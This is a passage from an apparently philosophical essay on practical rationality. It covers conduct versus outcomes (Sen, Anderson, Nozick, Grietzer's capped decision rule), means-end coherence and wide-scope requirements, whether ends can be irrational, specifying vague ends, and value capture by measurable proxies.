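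Sen applied the same idea to the warrior Arjuna, who hesitates in the Indian epic *Mahabharata* before a battle against his own relatives. His adviser Krishna tells him to do his duty and not think about the consequences. Sen took Arjuna's side. For Sen, the deaths matter, and so do two facts that a casualty report would leave out: Arjuna would be doing the killing, and many of the dead would be people he loves.

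Sen's method allows an agent to honour a value and still choose the outcome she ranks highest, but it doesn't determine how bad it is to grab the chair. Elizabeth Anderson and Robert Nozick had different ideas about where that judgment should come from.

### Actions that express or symbolise something

Anderson, a philosopher, argued in her 1993 book *Value in Ethics and Economics* that an action is rational if it adequately expresses the attitudes it makes sense to have towards people and things. She thought that we value things in different ways, such as loving our children, respecting strangers and admiring a great pianist, and that outcomes matter mainly because the people in them do. A man who flies home for an old friend's funeral may struggle to name a result that justifies the fare, since the friend won't know and a letter might have comforted the family just as well. On Anderson's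 view he doesn't need such a result, because going is a way of caring about his friend.

Results still matter on this view. Someone who loves a sick child wants the medicine to work, and buying one she knows is useless would be a poor expression of love. Anderson's theory explains better than Sen's why conduct matters, but it gives less help with hard choices. If the man must choose between going to the funeral and using the fare to get his sister out of debt, either action would express something he cares about. Anderson didn't think he could decide by measuring both on one scale. He has to judge which action makes more sense given his relationships, and two thoughtful people might judge differently.

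Nozick, writing in the same year in *The Nature of Rationality*, did put everything on one scale. He thought an action can stand for something beyond itself, and that some of the value of what it stands for can flow back to the action. He called this symbolic utility. He then proposed that agents choose the action with the highest decision value:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU is causal expected utility, which counts what action A would bring about. EEU is evidential expected utility, which also counts what the agent would learn from having done A. SU is symbolic utility, and each W is the weight she gives to the corresponding utility.

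Suppose a man gave up smoking last year and a friend offers him a cigarette. One cigarette would give him some pleasure and do him almost no harm, so accepting has a causal score of 2. But former smokers who accept one usually go back to smoking, so accepting would be evidence that he will too, and its evidential score is −3. Accepting would also symbolize giving in, and he gives it a symbolic score of −5. Refusing scores 0 on all three. If he weights the scores at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, accepting has a decision value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) + 0.3 × (−5) = −1.1, and he should refuse. Without the symbolic term, the total would be 0.4, and he should accept.

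The formula treats conduct as one consideration among several, but symbols can also keep people attached to things that don't work. One of Nozick's examples was drug laws, which people may keep supporting for what they symbolize even if the laws fail to reduce drug use. Much of what people care about in their own conduct also isn't symbolic. Telling a friend the truth, for example, is an instance of honesty rather than a symbol of it. Nozick's extra term can include the value of such conduct, but his explanation of where that value comes from doesn't fit it very well.

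### "Promote x x-ingly"

Pettit treated promoting and honouring as competing responses to a value. Peli Grietzer argued in *After Orthogonality*, a February 2026 essay in The Gradient, that the two belong together for many of the things people value most. He wrote the essay partly to say what kind of values AI systems should have, but his main examples are human activities such as mathematics, art and friendship.

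Grietzer starts by asking what such activities are for. If a mathematician's work were valuable only as an exercise of her reason, it would be a kind of ritual, but she wants to get somewhere with it. It is also hard to say how the value could lie only in what the work leads to, since mathematics mostly leads to more mathematics. His answer is that she tries to promote mathematical excellence by doing excellent mathematics. His general formula is "promote x x-ingly". For example, a person who cares about kindness tries to make herself and others kinder, and does so kindly.

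Grietzer takes the mathematics example from Terence Tao, who tried to say what good mathematics is. Tao listed many qualities, such as elegance, clarity and rigour, and noticed that work with one of them tends to lead to later work with many of the others. The best work is also part of a larger story, building on earlier achievements and opening the way to new ones. Mathematicians often sense that a result is "on to something" before they can say what. As Grietzer reads Tao, a piece of mathematics is excellent partly because it builds on earlier excellent work and partly because it tends to lead to more.

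Grietzer thinks it is artificial to split this into an end (a large total of elegant proofs and strong theorems) and a means (an eye for promising work), and he applies the point to how people reflect on their values. A consequentialist who notices that freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable will often conclude that freedom matters only as a means to health and comfort. Grietzer would count the same fact as evidence that freedom is worth caring about for itself, because it fits into a set of good things that support one another. He points out that people who defend research in quantum physics often mention the technology it produced, without meaning that only the technology matters.

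This describes well how people talk, but mutual support doesn't always show that something is worth having for its own sake. Money supports health, comfort and freedom, which in turn help people earn more money, yet few people would conclude that money is valuable in itself. Something else must distinguish money from freedom, and most of us would look for it by asking which we would still want if it stopped bringing other benefits.

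The account works only if, as a matter of fact, acting in the valued way also spreads the value. Grietzer calls this the "material efficacy condition". In mathematics, for example, the most excellent work a mathematician can do must also be roughly the work that most helps future mathematics. He limits the comparison to mathematical work, because robbing a bank to endow a department might help more. He also allows exceptions. If a billionaire promised 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the long division would help mathematics enormously without being excellent.

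His requirement for kindness is weaker. There should almost always be an act that is very kind and also does a lot to spread kindness, even if the kindest act isn't the one that spreads it most.

### A rule that caps future benefits

The essay turns the formula into a decision rule. Each act gets two scores, one for how kind it is and one for how much kindness to expect in the agent's later acts if she does it. Both scores have a maximum, which is lower for future kindness. The agent adds the two scores and chooses the act with the highest total. Grietzer mentions that a richer rule could add a third score for other people's future kindness.

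He gives no numbers, so suppose an act can score from 0 to 10 for its own kindness and from 0 to 3 for its effect on later acts. Omar's flatmate has just failed an exam and is miserable. Omar has a place on a course for hospice volunteers that starts tonight and would make him a kinder person for years. He could miss the course and spend the evening with her. He could talk to her for an hour, promise to be back by ten and then go to the course. Or he could make her feel guilty for being upset, so that she tells him to leave at once.

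| | Kindness of the act (0–10) | Kindness of later acts (0–3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay all evening | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Talk, then go to the course | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Make her feel guilty and go | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Omar should talk to her and then go. If he wanted only to honour kindness, he would stay, because 9 is more than 8. The rule lets him give up a little kindness now for a lot later.

The cap matters most when the stakes are high. Suppose Omar could manipulate his flatmate into also paying for a new hospice, where he would be kind to dying people for the rest of his life. Someone who only wanted to maximize total kindness would do it if there were enough future patients. Under the rule, this future still adds only 3 points, so an act that is more than 3 points less kind than an alternative can never beat it, however much good would follow. Nozick's formula has no such limit, so large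 enough consequences outweigh any symbolic drawback.

The rule can still permit manipulation, however. If the kindest thing Omar could do scored only 4 and had no effect on his later acts, the manipulative option would beat it by 5 to 4. He would then be choosing the worse of two fairly unkind acts for the sake of the future. Someone who thinks that manipulating a friend is never acceptable will find the rule too permissive. Another drawback is that once two acts have both reached the cap of 3, the rule treats a large future benefit the same as an enormous one.

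Grietzer thinks the future should count for so little partly because people know less about it. They have a fairly good idea of what it is to treat somebody kindly this evening, but a much poorer idea of what a world with the greatest possible amount of kindness would be like. Whatever a single-minded maximiser produced probably wouldn't be what they meant by kindness. He uses science as a similar case. A scientist who is sure she is right could try to spread her view by bribery and slander, and Liam Kofi Bright has argued that a pure concern for truth can lead scientists to fraud. If she publishes her evidence instead, other people can find out if she is wrong.

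This supports giving the distant future modest weight, because predictions about it are poor. It gives less support to a fixed cap, because some future benefits are easy to predict. If Omar knew that one unkind remark tonight would prevent years of his own cruelty, ignorance about the future would be no reason to hold back. To justify holding back, he would have to say that he minds being cruel tonight in a way that his later conduct can't make up for, which is the conduct version again.

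### When good conduct doesn't spread

Whether Grietzer's condition holds depends on facts about the world. In his example, someone who dreams of great acting could first become President of the United States, after which every famous director would want to work with her. Or she could start in a regional theatre, act well, and get invitations from better and better directors. The condition holds if good acting earns her enough skill and reputation to make up for skipping politics. If regional theatres taught her nothing and no director ever visited them, the condition would fail, and she would do more great acting by going into politics first.

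A version of the same problem arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Promoting cooperation cooperatively fails there if it means cooperating with everybody, because that lets defectors spread, but it does much better if it means playing tit for tat. So whether the condition holds can depend on how an agent describes the value, though she can't describe it any way she likes. If "kindness" included whatever spreads kindness, the condition would always hold and so would rule nothing out.

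One reader made this kind of complaint about Grietzer's earlier post *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, calling the idea "meaningless, or tautological". Grietzer replied by pointing to his decision rule and to the requirement that kind acts reliably lead to more kindness. The reply works as long as people can recognise a kind act without asking what it will lead to, and usually they can. Mathematics is a harder case because, on his account, the excellence of mathematical work depends partly on what it leads to. But a mathematician can still recognise a clear exposition or an elegant proof today, and whether such work leads to more of it is a factual question.

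When the condition holds, an agent who follows the rule can tell Pettit that honouring kindness gives up very little of it, so she and a sensible promoter would do nearly the same things. When the condition fails, the rule still gives her a definite answer, usually to keep acting kindly, but she ends up with noticeably less kindness in the world than she could have had, and she has to explain why that is acceptable. Grietzer thinks this loss is desirable in such abnormal circumstances, because he distrusts what a maximiser would produce. Pettit would object that she is letting the thing she values decline in order to avoid acting unkindly herself.

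It is also uncertain whether she will stay honest. In *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, Grietzer says that we should expect such values to be natural and robust only where the valued way of acting promotes itself. People repeat what works, and an honest trader in a market full of cheats gets little encouragement. She may become less honest, or lose her business to someone who was always less honest. This prediction doesn't show that she was wrong to be honest, but it does give her a practical reason to look for a different market or for allies who will make honesty profitable, both of which she can do honestly.

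### Rewriting conduct as an outcome

A decision theorist may think the whole dispute rests on describing outcomes in too little detail. If Omar counts having manipulated his flatmate as part of the outcome, the conduct version becomes a more detailed outcome version. Philosophers call this consequentializing, and Sen's comprehensive outcomes make it look easy. Grietzer accepts that one can rewrite any way of acting as a utility function, and that his own examples may fit expected utility theory, though with functions that look unnatural.

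One reply is that rewriting on this scale makes the theory trivial. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else, she maximises utility perfectly, whether she is a saint, a thief or someone who acts at random. If "she promotes what she values" is true of everyone, it can't be the advice Pettit meant to give, which was supposed to rule out refusing to tell one lie to prevent two.

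We can still draw the distinction after the rewriting by looking at what the utilities depend on. Grietzer suggests taking a complete history of the world and changing only whether the agent performs the act. If her utility hardly changes, she is a consequentialist in the ordinary sense, but if it changes a lot, she cares about the act itself. Omar's utility does change, since he would mind having manipulated his flatmate even if she never noticed and everything else turned out the same. A philosopher can call Omar's theory consequentialist and still see that he differs from someone who would mind only if the flatmate were hurt.

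Another reply is that two moral theories can agree about which acts are right and still disagree about why. Douglas Portmore, who defends consequentializing, accepts this. A man may keep a promise because breaking it would make the world worse, or because he gave his word to somebody who is relying on him, and the same utility function can describe his choice in either case. Portmore favors rewriting theories this way because he finds it plausible that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. Someone who thinks the reverse, that Omar prefers the outcome without manipulation because he has reason not to manipulate people, can accept the utility function but reject Portmore's explanation.

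Schroeder (2016), in *Consequentializing and its consequences*, distinguishes three arguments that philosophers usually treat as a single argument for the rewriting, and shows that two of them are incompatible. He thinks none of them seriously threatens a committed non-consequentialist. He also thinks this matters for economics and decision theory as well as ethics. That seems right, at least for the numbers, since the formula could use Ana's penalty for rushing a tired friend, but she had to decide how large it should be.

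Some concerns for conduct also probably don't fit into a recognisable kind of utility function. Suppose a woman thinks she shouldn't lie even to prevent more lies. A ranking that counts everyone's lies equally would favour lying in that case, so she gives her own lies ten times the weight of other people's. She would still tell one lie today to stop herself from telling two next week. If she thinks she shouldn't do that either, she needs to give extra weight to lies told now, and next week that extra weight has to move to lies told then. She then ranks the same complete history of the world differently on different days. Her rankings can still be expressed mathematically, but she no longer looks much like someone working towards a stable goal.

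Campbell Brown showed in 2011 that some moral theories can't be rewritten as consequentialist if consequentialism is defined reasonably strictly. Some of these theories allow dilemmas in which every option is wrong, such as a choice between betraying one friend and betraying another. In any ranking of a finite number of options, at least one comes top, so a theory that permits the best option always permits something. It can rank betraying the first friend as less bad, but it can't also count that choice as wrong. A defender could loosen the definition to include such theories, but the looser it gets, the less it means to call a theory consequentialist. Many people will be content to deny that such dilemmas exist. Someone who has faced one may not be, because she would have to give up a belief about how she ought to treat her friends to make it fit the mathematics.

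## Fitting means to goals, and dropping or revising a goal

Whatever an agent values, she also has to act on it. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she has resolved to buy a certain car. She agrees that she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. We can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing whether the car is worth buying. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Joseph Raz (2005) used a similar conversation to ask what the fault is.

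### Three ways out of incoherence

Most philosophers would say that the buyer lacks means-end coherence. An agent is means-end incoherent if three things are true of her at once:

1. She intends an end.
2. She believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means.
3. She doesn't intend that means.

The wording is careful because looser versions would count rational people as irrational. It refers to intentions rather than wants because wants can conflict harmlessly. In an example from Jonathan Way's encyclopedia article *Instrumental Rationality*, somebody wants to finish a paper tonight and also to see a film on its last showing. He will fail to take the means to one of these, but that doesn't make him irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples for the other conditions. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska needn't intend to fly if she could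 also go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth must intend to use her instruments, but she needn't intend the pain she knows she will cause, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. And a new doctoral student needn't yet intend to hand in the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to do it when the time comes.

Given these exceptions, real incoherence may be fairly rare. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), a later reply to his critics, Raz pointed out that a man can intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years, make no plans and give up the idea after ten, without ever being irrational.

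The car buyer can resolve this conflict in three ways. She can form the intention to make an offer, drop the goal of buying the car, or revise her belief that she has to make an offer. She might revise that belief if she learns that the seller is about to name a price himself.

If success means hitting a set target, the buyer fails by giving up the car, and the only question is how to get her to make the offer. On the broad reading of success, giving up the car may be the best thing she can do. Raz notes that reluctance to take the means is sometimes evidence of a good reason to abandon the end. For example, a buyer who keeps putting off the offer may have half noticed that she would rather keep the money.

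Coherence also leaves open which means to choose when several would achieve the goal. Way's example is a trip from London to Paris. Flying may be the most efficient route, but it can be rational to take a slower one that lets the traveller see friends on the way.

Even a necessary means to a goal can be a doubtful choice if the agent probably won't take the remaining steps. In a well-known case, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and is the best person to do it, but if he accepts the invitation he will very likely never write the review. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who devised the case, thought that he should decline. Others object that he would then be excusing himself from one duty on the grounds that he will neglect another. The objection is strongest if he could write the review by deciding to. Declining is easier to defend if he has honestly tried and failed to write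 the last six reviews he agreed to.

### When the end is wicked

Philosophers use the term "bootstrapping" for creating a reason to do something just by adopting a goal that requires it, and most of them think it is impossible. As Raz observes, a would-be murderer can't create a reason to poison somebody by making the death his goal. But the simple rule that if you have an end, you ought to take the means would allow bootstrapping. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. By this rule, he ought to intend to kill his rival, and he could have brought this about just by intending to stay in power.

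One repair is to apply the "ought" only to means that are necessary for ends the agent ought to achieve. The ruler then has no duty to kill. But Way describes two cases this rule doesn't cover. Someone who chooses the beach when the mountains would have been just as good was never obliged to go there, yet she is irrational if she intends to go and won't get in the car. And a man who decides, against his own better judgment, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife still seems muddled if he takes no steps towards it.

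A more popular repair changes how much of the rule the word "required" governs:

| Formulation | What it requires of the ruler |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope | If he intends to stay in power and believes that this depends on his intending to kill his rival, he is required to intend to kill his rival. |
| Wide scope | He is required to do at least one of these: give up the intention to stay in power, give up the belief, or intend to kill his rival. |

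The wide-scope version forbids only the combination. The ruler can satisfy it by giving up power, so we can call him incoherent without recommending murder. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, trace the idea to philosophers of the 1970s and 1980s, among them Stephen Darwall. Darwall wanted to resist the argument that, because it is irrational to ignore the means to one's ends, all of one's reasons depend on one's ends. He imagined a person who intends to kill someone as violently as possible, believes that this requires a cleaver, and doesn't intend to use one. This person's attitudes are incoherent, but that doesn't mean he has a good reason to use a cleaver.

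Critics raise the symmetry objection, which is that the wide-scope version treats the three ways of becoming coherent as equals when they don't seem equal. If the car buyer decided that she could buy the car without making an offer, just because she didn't feel like making one, she would become coherent by wishful thinking. Dropping the end also looks to some philosophers more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

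The wishful thinking is a fault, but we can explain why without giving up the wide-scope version. Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish structural rationality, which concerns whether an agent's attitudes fit together, from substantive rationality, which concerns whether she has good reasons for each of them. The buyer has no evidence that people can buy cars without making offers, so her new belief is substantively irrational even though it fits her intentions. If a requirement covers only how attitudes fit together, which attitude she should give up can depend on the evidence and the merits of the car.

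A harder problem arises when the ruler can't give up either his ambition or his belief, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*. He can then satisfy the requirement only by intending the killing. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to do whatever that takes, then he ought to intend the killing after all. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves, and a man who can't revise his ends isn't governing himself in that part of his life. This answer works for a ruler acting under a compulsion. It works less well for one who doesn't know that he is stuck, thinks the matter over carefully and decides on murder, since he seems to be governing himself. Another answer is to deny that he ought to be coherent at all.

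### Is there any reason to be coherent?

Raz took roughly this line. He accepted that we have reasons to take means, but he thought they come from the value of what the means would achieve, whether or not we have made it our end. He imagined a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career. Feeding her two-year-old isn't one of her ends, but she still has a reason to feed him, and therefore a reason to buy food. The would-be murderer has an end but no reason to take the means to it. So having an end is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a reason to take the means.

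Raz thought that the car buyer is at fault because her ability to respond to what she takes to be reasons isn't working properly, and that the same failure can occur where means aren't involved. A lecturer who believes he ought to care about teaching well, but doesn't, is weak-willed. A lecturer who does care, but can't bring himself to comment on his students' essays, is weak-willed in the same way. Only the second has failed to take the means to an end, but Raz thought that both fall short of the same standard. He concluded that no special kind of rationality governs means and ends, and that philosophers who believe in one are accepting a myth.

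He also thought that the wide-scope rule still allows bootstrapping. Suppose the ruler has a reason either to give up power or to kill his rival. Killing the rival is one way of doing what the ruler has reason to do, so on this argument the ruler has a reason to kill him. John Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, rejected the inference. Suppose you have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could avoid it by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but you have no reason at all to kill yourself.

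Raz replied that strong reasons against an act don't show that there is no reason for it, and that perhaps there is a tiny reason here which it would be misleading to mention. But this defence would help his opponents just as much. His argument needs the reason to be absurd in the ruler's case and harmless in the case of lunch, yet if we can accept a negligible reason for suicide, we can also accept one for the ruler to kill his rival. Bootstrapping would then no longer be an objection to the wide-scope rule.

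David Sobel disputed Raz's claim that instrumental rationality is a myth. In *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005), he suggested that Raz's examples may be failures about means, since someone who can't bring himself to adopt a worthwhile end may have the further end of not wasting his time. Even if they aren't, Sobel thought it hasty to abolish a category because the same mistake also occurs just outside it. We could widen the category to include every failure to follow one's own advice, which would still differ from failing to find out what is valuable. He compared the first kind of failure to an invalid argument and the second to a valid argument with false premises. He remarked that Raz's paper would have seemed less provocative if its title had said only that instrumental rationality covers a few more cases than people thought.

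Sobel seems right to keep this distinction. We also need it to describe the ruler who bungles a murder through dithering. His aim is a worse fault than his dithering, and it would be odd to use one word for both.

Niko Kolodny, a co-author of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality, has raised the most persistent doubts about whether we have reason to be coherent. A reason to believe something is usually evidence that it is true, while a reason to intend something is usually that it would do some good. It is hard to see what kind of reason could apply to a combination of beliefs and intentions. Saying that coherent people generally do better doesn't help much, because a person can become coherent by giving up the belief or intention she had most reason to keep.

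In Kolodny's own account, coherence only appears to have authority. When the friend tells the car buyer that she is being irrational, he is pointing out what she herself already thinks she has reason to do. This explanation fits many cases, including most arguments between friends, but it fits less well when an agent becomes coherent by going against her own judgment. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss, knows that she should give up the idea, and instead resolves the tension by deciding to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to do it. Her plan has become coherent, even though she has gone against what she thinks she has reason to do.

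Broome's changes of view show how unsettled the question is. He once wrote as if coherence gives us reasons, but admitted in 2005 that he had been careless and had no grounds for saying so. Two years later, in *Is rationality normative?*, he still could not find a satisfactory argument for it. Shackel reports that by 2013 Broome believed rationality does give us reasons, though he rejected the arguments he had examined.

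Way has proposed a modest reason to be coherent that may be enough for everyday purposes. Intending an end takes effort, because a person has to keep track of her progress and look out for opportunities. That effort is wasted if she won't take a step she believes is essential. The car buyer who reads reviews every evening should either make an offer or give up on buying a car. This gives her a reason to resolve the incoherence but no reason to prefer one way of resolving it, so it doesn't encourage the ruler to kill anyone.

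### "In order to" and "for the sake of"

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Kurt Sylvan thinks the whole debate gives means and ends too large a role. He reserves the term "instrumental reasoning" for its plainest form, in which someone intends to bring about a state of affairs and picks something that will help produce it. A government that disarms to bring about peace reasons this way.

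Suppose a man thinks he should respect his flatmate's privacy. He considers what this involves and decides to knock and wait for an answer. On Sylvan's account, knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts to at that moment, not a means of increasing the amount of respected privacy in the world. He knocks for the sake of a value, and Sylvan believes that "for the sake of" relations like this hold practical reasoning together much better than chains of means and ends do.

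This is partly a dispute about words, since the usual definition of means includes actions that are part of the end, as knocking is here. But it also matters in practice. If knocking is a device for producing respected privacy, it makes sense to look for a more efficient one, such as going in quietly while his flatmate is asleep and never mentioning it. Nobody who respects his flatmate would consider that an improvement. Sylvan's account therefore suits the conduct version of the broad reading. It is less convincing as a replacement for instrumental reasoning in general, because the man who knocks for the sake of privacy may also have to move a bicycle in order to reach the door.

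### Projects that never fall due today

Means-end coherence concerns an agent's attitudes at a single time. Many important ends take years and have no clear point of failure. Suppose a novelist intends to finish a book in about three years, which gives her roughly a thousand evenings. She could watch television on any one of them and still finish. She never believes that the book depends on her working that particular evening, so her attitudes are coherent every evening, even if she watches television on all of them and has no book after three years.

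Sergio Tenenbaum developed a theory of such cases in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020). He holds that an agent can be irrational over a stretch of time without being irrational at any moment within it. The novelist failed by writing too little over the three years, but there needn't be a particular evening on which she went wrong. Tenenbaum thinks we can't find such an evening by giving each one an expected utility, because ends like hers are too vague to fix those numbers. She wants to write a reasonably good book in a reasonable time, and that goal doesn't determine the value of one evening.

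He applies the same idea to a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that causes him pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step seems worth taking. By the end he has ten million dollars and is in such agony that he would gladly return it all to stop the pain. He has won as much money as he could, but he also wanted a life without much pain, which is a vague end. He should have stopped at a setting where both the money and the pain were acceptable, even though no single setting was the right one.

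Tenenbaum bases his theory on actions rather than states of mind so that it can account for long projects. On his theory, instrumental rationality relates what a person is already doing to the further things she does as means to it. An action can have gaps. Someone who checks on the cat between turning on the oven and whipping the eggs is still baking a cake while she does so.

Brunero's *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* argues that this starting point is too narrow. In his example, a swimmer has decided to race tomorrow. She knows that she must register, and online registration is about to close, but she doesn't intend to register. She is plainly irrational, but she hasn't yet done anything towards racing, so the theory has no action to assess. Tenenbaum can answer that forming the intention was the start of the action, with a gap after it. But a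 gap needs action on both sides, and she may never do anything else. Brunero proposes assessing intentions for the future as well as actions, which seems to require little change to the theory.

His other objection concerns Tenenbaum's claim that an agent is irrational if she knowingly fails to pursue some means sufficient for her end. Patty, the head of a philosophy department, wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses to do it and lobbies committees instead, which may not work. She doesn't seem irrational. Tenenbaum could say that her end is now only to *try* to get the hire, and lobbying is sufficient for that. But Brunero points out that Patty could use the same excuse if she only had to collect some forms from the mathematics building to get the hire, and wouldn't go because she had a phobia of the building. In that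 case she does seem irrational.

Brunero concludes that the difference lies in whether Patty has good reasons for refusing, which a theory about means alone can't settle. The broad reading offers a less demanding answer. The honest Patty cares on reflection about not blackmailing people, so she would sacrifice something she values by doing it. The phobic Patty presumably wishes she weren't afraid of the building. We can tell them apart by asking what each values on reflection, without judging whether those values are good. This is enough unless someone's considered values can be mistaken.

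### Can an end be irrational?

David Hume thought that goals can't be contrary to reason, at least as ends. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* describes Hume's view as being that the only genuine practical reason is theoretical reason working in the service of desire, for instance by calculating means. Hume allowed that we can loosely call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, as when we fear something that doesn't exist, or if it leads us to choose means that won't work. Otherwise, he thought, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

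The Humean view leaves more room to criticize a person's ends than people often suppose. A Humean can tell a man that his end rests on a mistake, that he will hate it when he gets it, or that it will wreck other things he wants more. She can also recommend new ends. Way notes that a person who wants pleasure may have a reason to care about friends for their own sake, because people who do so get more pleasure. Most arguments that change people's minds about a career or a marriage are of this kind.

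She can't criticise an end that survives all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button to press. If what he ought to do depends only on his desires, he ought to press it. Many philosophers take this as a reason to base "ought" on what is valuable instead. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argued that the Humean position also undermines itself, because nobody can be required to take the means to an end unless something requires her to adopt the end. The case of the man pursuing his neighbour's wife counts against this claim, because he seems muddled when he neglects the means, even though nothing required him to have that end and he knows he shouldn't have it.

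A Humean can say that the madman is wicked without being irrational. Derek Parfit looked for a case that didn't involve wickedness. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except that he is indifferent to those that will come on a Tuesday. On Monday he will choose agony on Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will be his and will hurt just as much, and when Tuesday comes he will mind it like anyone else. Parfit thought that this pattern of concern is irrational in itself, because a pain's coming on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less.

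The man's means fit his ends, so on Monday he breaks no rule of coherence. Nor is he shown to be irrational by the fact that on Tuesday he would badly want to undo his choice. A woman who signs up for a marathon may wish at the thirtieth kilometre that she hadn't, and still have chosen well. Sharon Street, who defends a Humean view, replied in 2009 that the man seems irrational mainly because we picture an ordinary person with a strange gap in his concern. If we imagine in detail someone who really doesn't mind the approach of Tuesday, he seems more like a very alien creature than a confused one.

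Street's reply may persuade someone who already doubts that pain gives everyone a reason to avoid it. Others will find it easier to give up Hume's principle than to say that the man is making no mistake. On the broad reading, the verdict depends on whether "everything the agent values" includes what he will value on Tuesday. If it does, we can criticise him without relying on Parfit's argument. Ends like his are rare, though. A much more common problem is that a person has a sensible end but doesn't know what would count as achieving it.

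### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not ends. A doctor, for instance, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai rejected this in his 1962 paper "Deliberation Is of Ends". He thought that people who deliberate seriously are usually working out what to aim at. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that Aristotle's Greek allows a similar view, because his phrase for what we deliberate about means "the things towards the end", which include whatever would count as achieving it. A person who wants an interesting holiday or a satisfying career has to work out what would count as one for him before he can look for means to it.

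Sylvan takes an example of this from the philosopher Henry Richardson. A diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish is a salad, and realises that the salad would be very nice. Eating the salad is what her vaguer wish has turned into, not a means to eating something light.

It takes longer to work out what being a good parent involves. Suppose Ruth has a nine-year-old son, and her firm offers her a better-paid job that would take her away three weeknights out of five. She wants to be a good parent but can't tell whether accepting would help. The salary would pay for a tutor, but she would have fewer evenings with her son. She could estimate the probability of every result and still not know which results to count in the job's favour.

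So she tries out some specifications, starting with Daniel getting into the selective school nearby. She tests it by imagining it fulfilled in a way she wouldn't like, where she drills him every night and he gets the place but stops telling her anything. She wouldn't call that good parenting, so the school is at most a part of it. She then considers just keeping him happy, but that would mean cancelling his dentist appointment. Finally, she thinks about the parents she admires, whose children trust them with bad news and can do things without them. She decides that good parenting means Daniel can rely on her and is learning to manage on his own.

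She decides that being someone Daniel can rely on this year, when he is nine, means being home to eat with him and listen to him on most weeknights, seeing that he can walk to school alone by the summer, and helping with his maths without doing it for him. Now she can look for means. Three nights away would leave her home on only two of five weeknights, so she asks whether the firm would accept one night away. She also plans to walk the route to school with him until he knows the crossings. Asking the firm is a means in Sylvan's strict sense, but listening to Daniel at dinner isn't, because it is part of being someone he can rely on.

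She may change the specification again when she sees what she would have to give up to carry it out. If she couldn't pay the rent without the new job, being reliable this year might mean providing a secure home and phoning every night.

However, she could choose whichever specification suits her. If she wanted the job badly enough, she might convince herself that a good parent is above all a good provider. She can guard against this by asking whether she would have said so before the offer came, and whether she would accept the same view from Daniel's father. These checks rely only on her own values, so Hume could accept them. But a parent who had reflected long and honestly and concluded that a good parent breaks a child's will would also pass them. We need to side with Parfit to say that this parent has misunderstood good parenting, rather than just that we oppose her.

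On the narrow reading, an agent can usually skip this work, because the rules of chess specify what counts as winning and the school specifies what counts as getting a place. On the broad reading, almost no goal comes already specified, and an agent who chooses means too early can end up efficiently pursuing the wrong thing. An agent who skips the work still acts on some specification, usually the one that is easiest to state. If Ruth had gone straight to looking for means, she would probably have tried to get Daniel into the school, since that goal comes with an exam date and a pass mark.

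## Keeping scores and targets from replacing values

Ruth was right not to start from the selective school, but she will still need something she can count. When a colleague asks her to stay for a late meeting, she can decide more easily from a target of being home for dinner four weeknights out of five than from "being someone Daniel can rely on". The dinners are a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for a value.

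Almost anyone with broad values needs some proxies, because nobody can consider everything she cares about in every decision. Targets also motivate people. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* (Swann, Buchan and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which setting goals increased physical activity by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Goals worked even when they weren't specific. Daily goals increased activity but weekly goals alone did not, so it seems to help if a target bears on what one does today.

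A proxy is also easy to explain. Ruth's manager will grasp "four nights a week" faster than an account of what makes a child trust his mother. Nguyen (2024) argues in *Value Capture* that this clarity is part of what makes measures dangerous, because a precise number has an advantage over a vague value both when we argue with others and when we think alone.

### How a measure comes to dominate

A relative of Nguyen's planned a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, and looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps, and they wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their step target for the day. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

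This is value capture, which on his full definition happens when three conditions hold:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
2. Her surroundings, often an institution, present her with an explicit version of some value, which is usually simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in the relevant part of her life.

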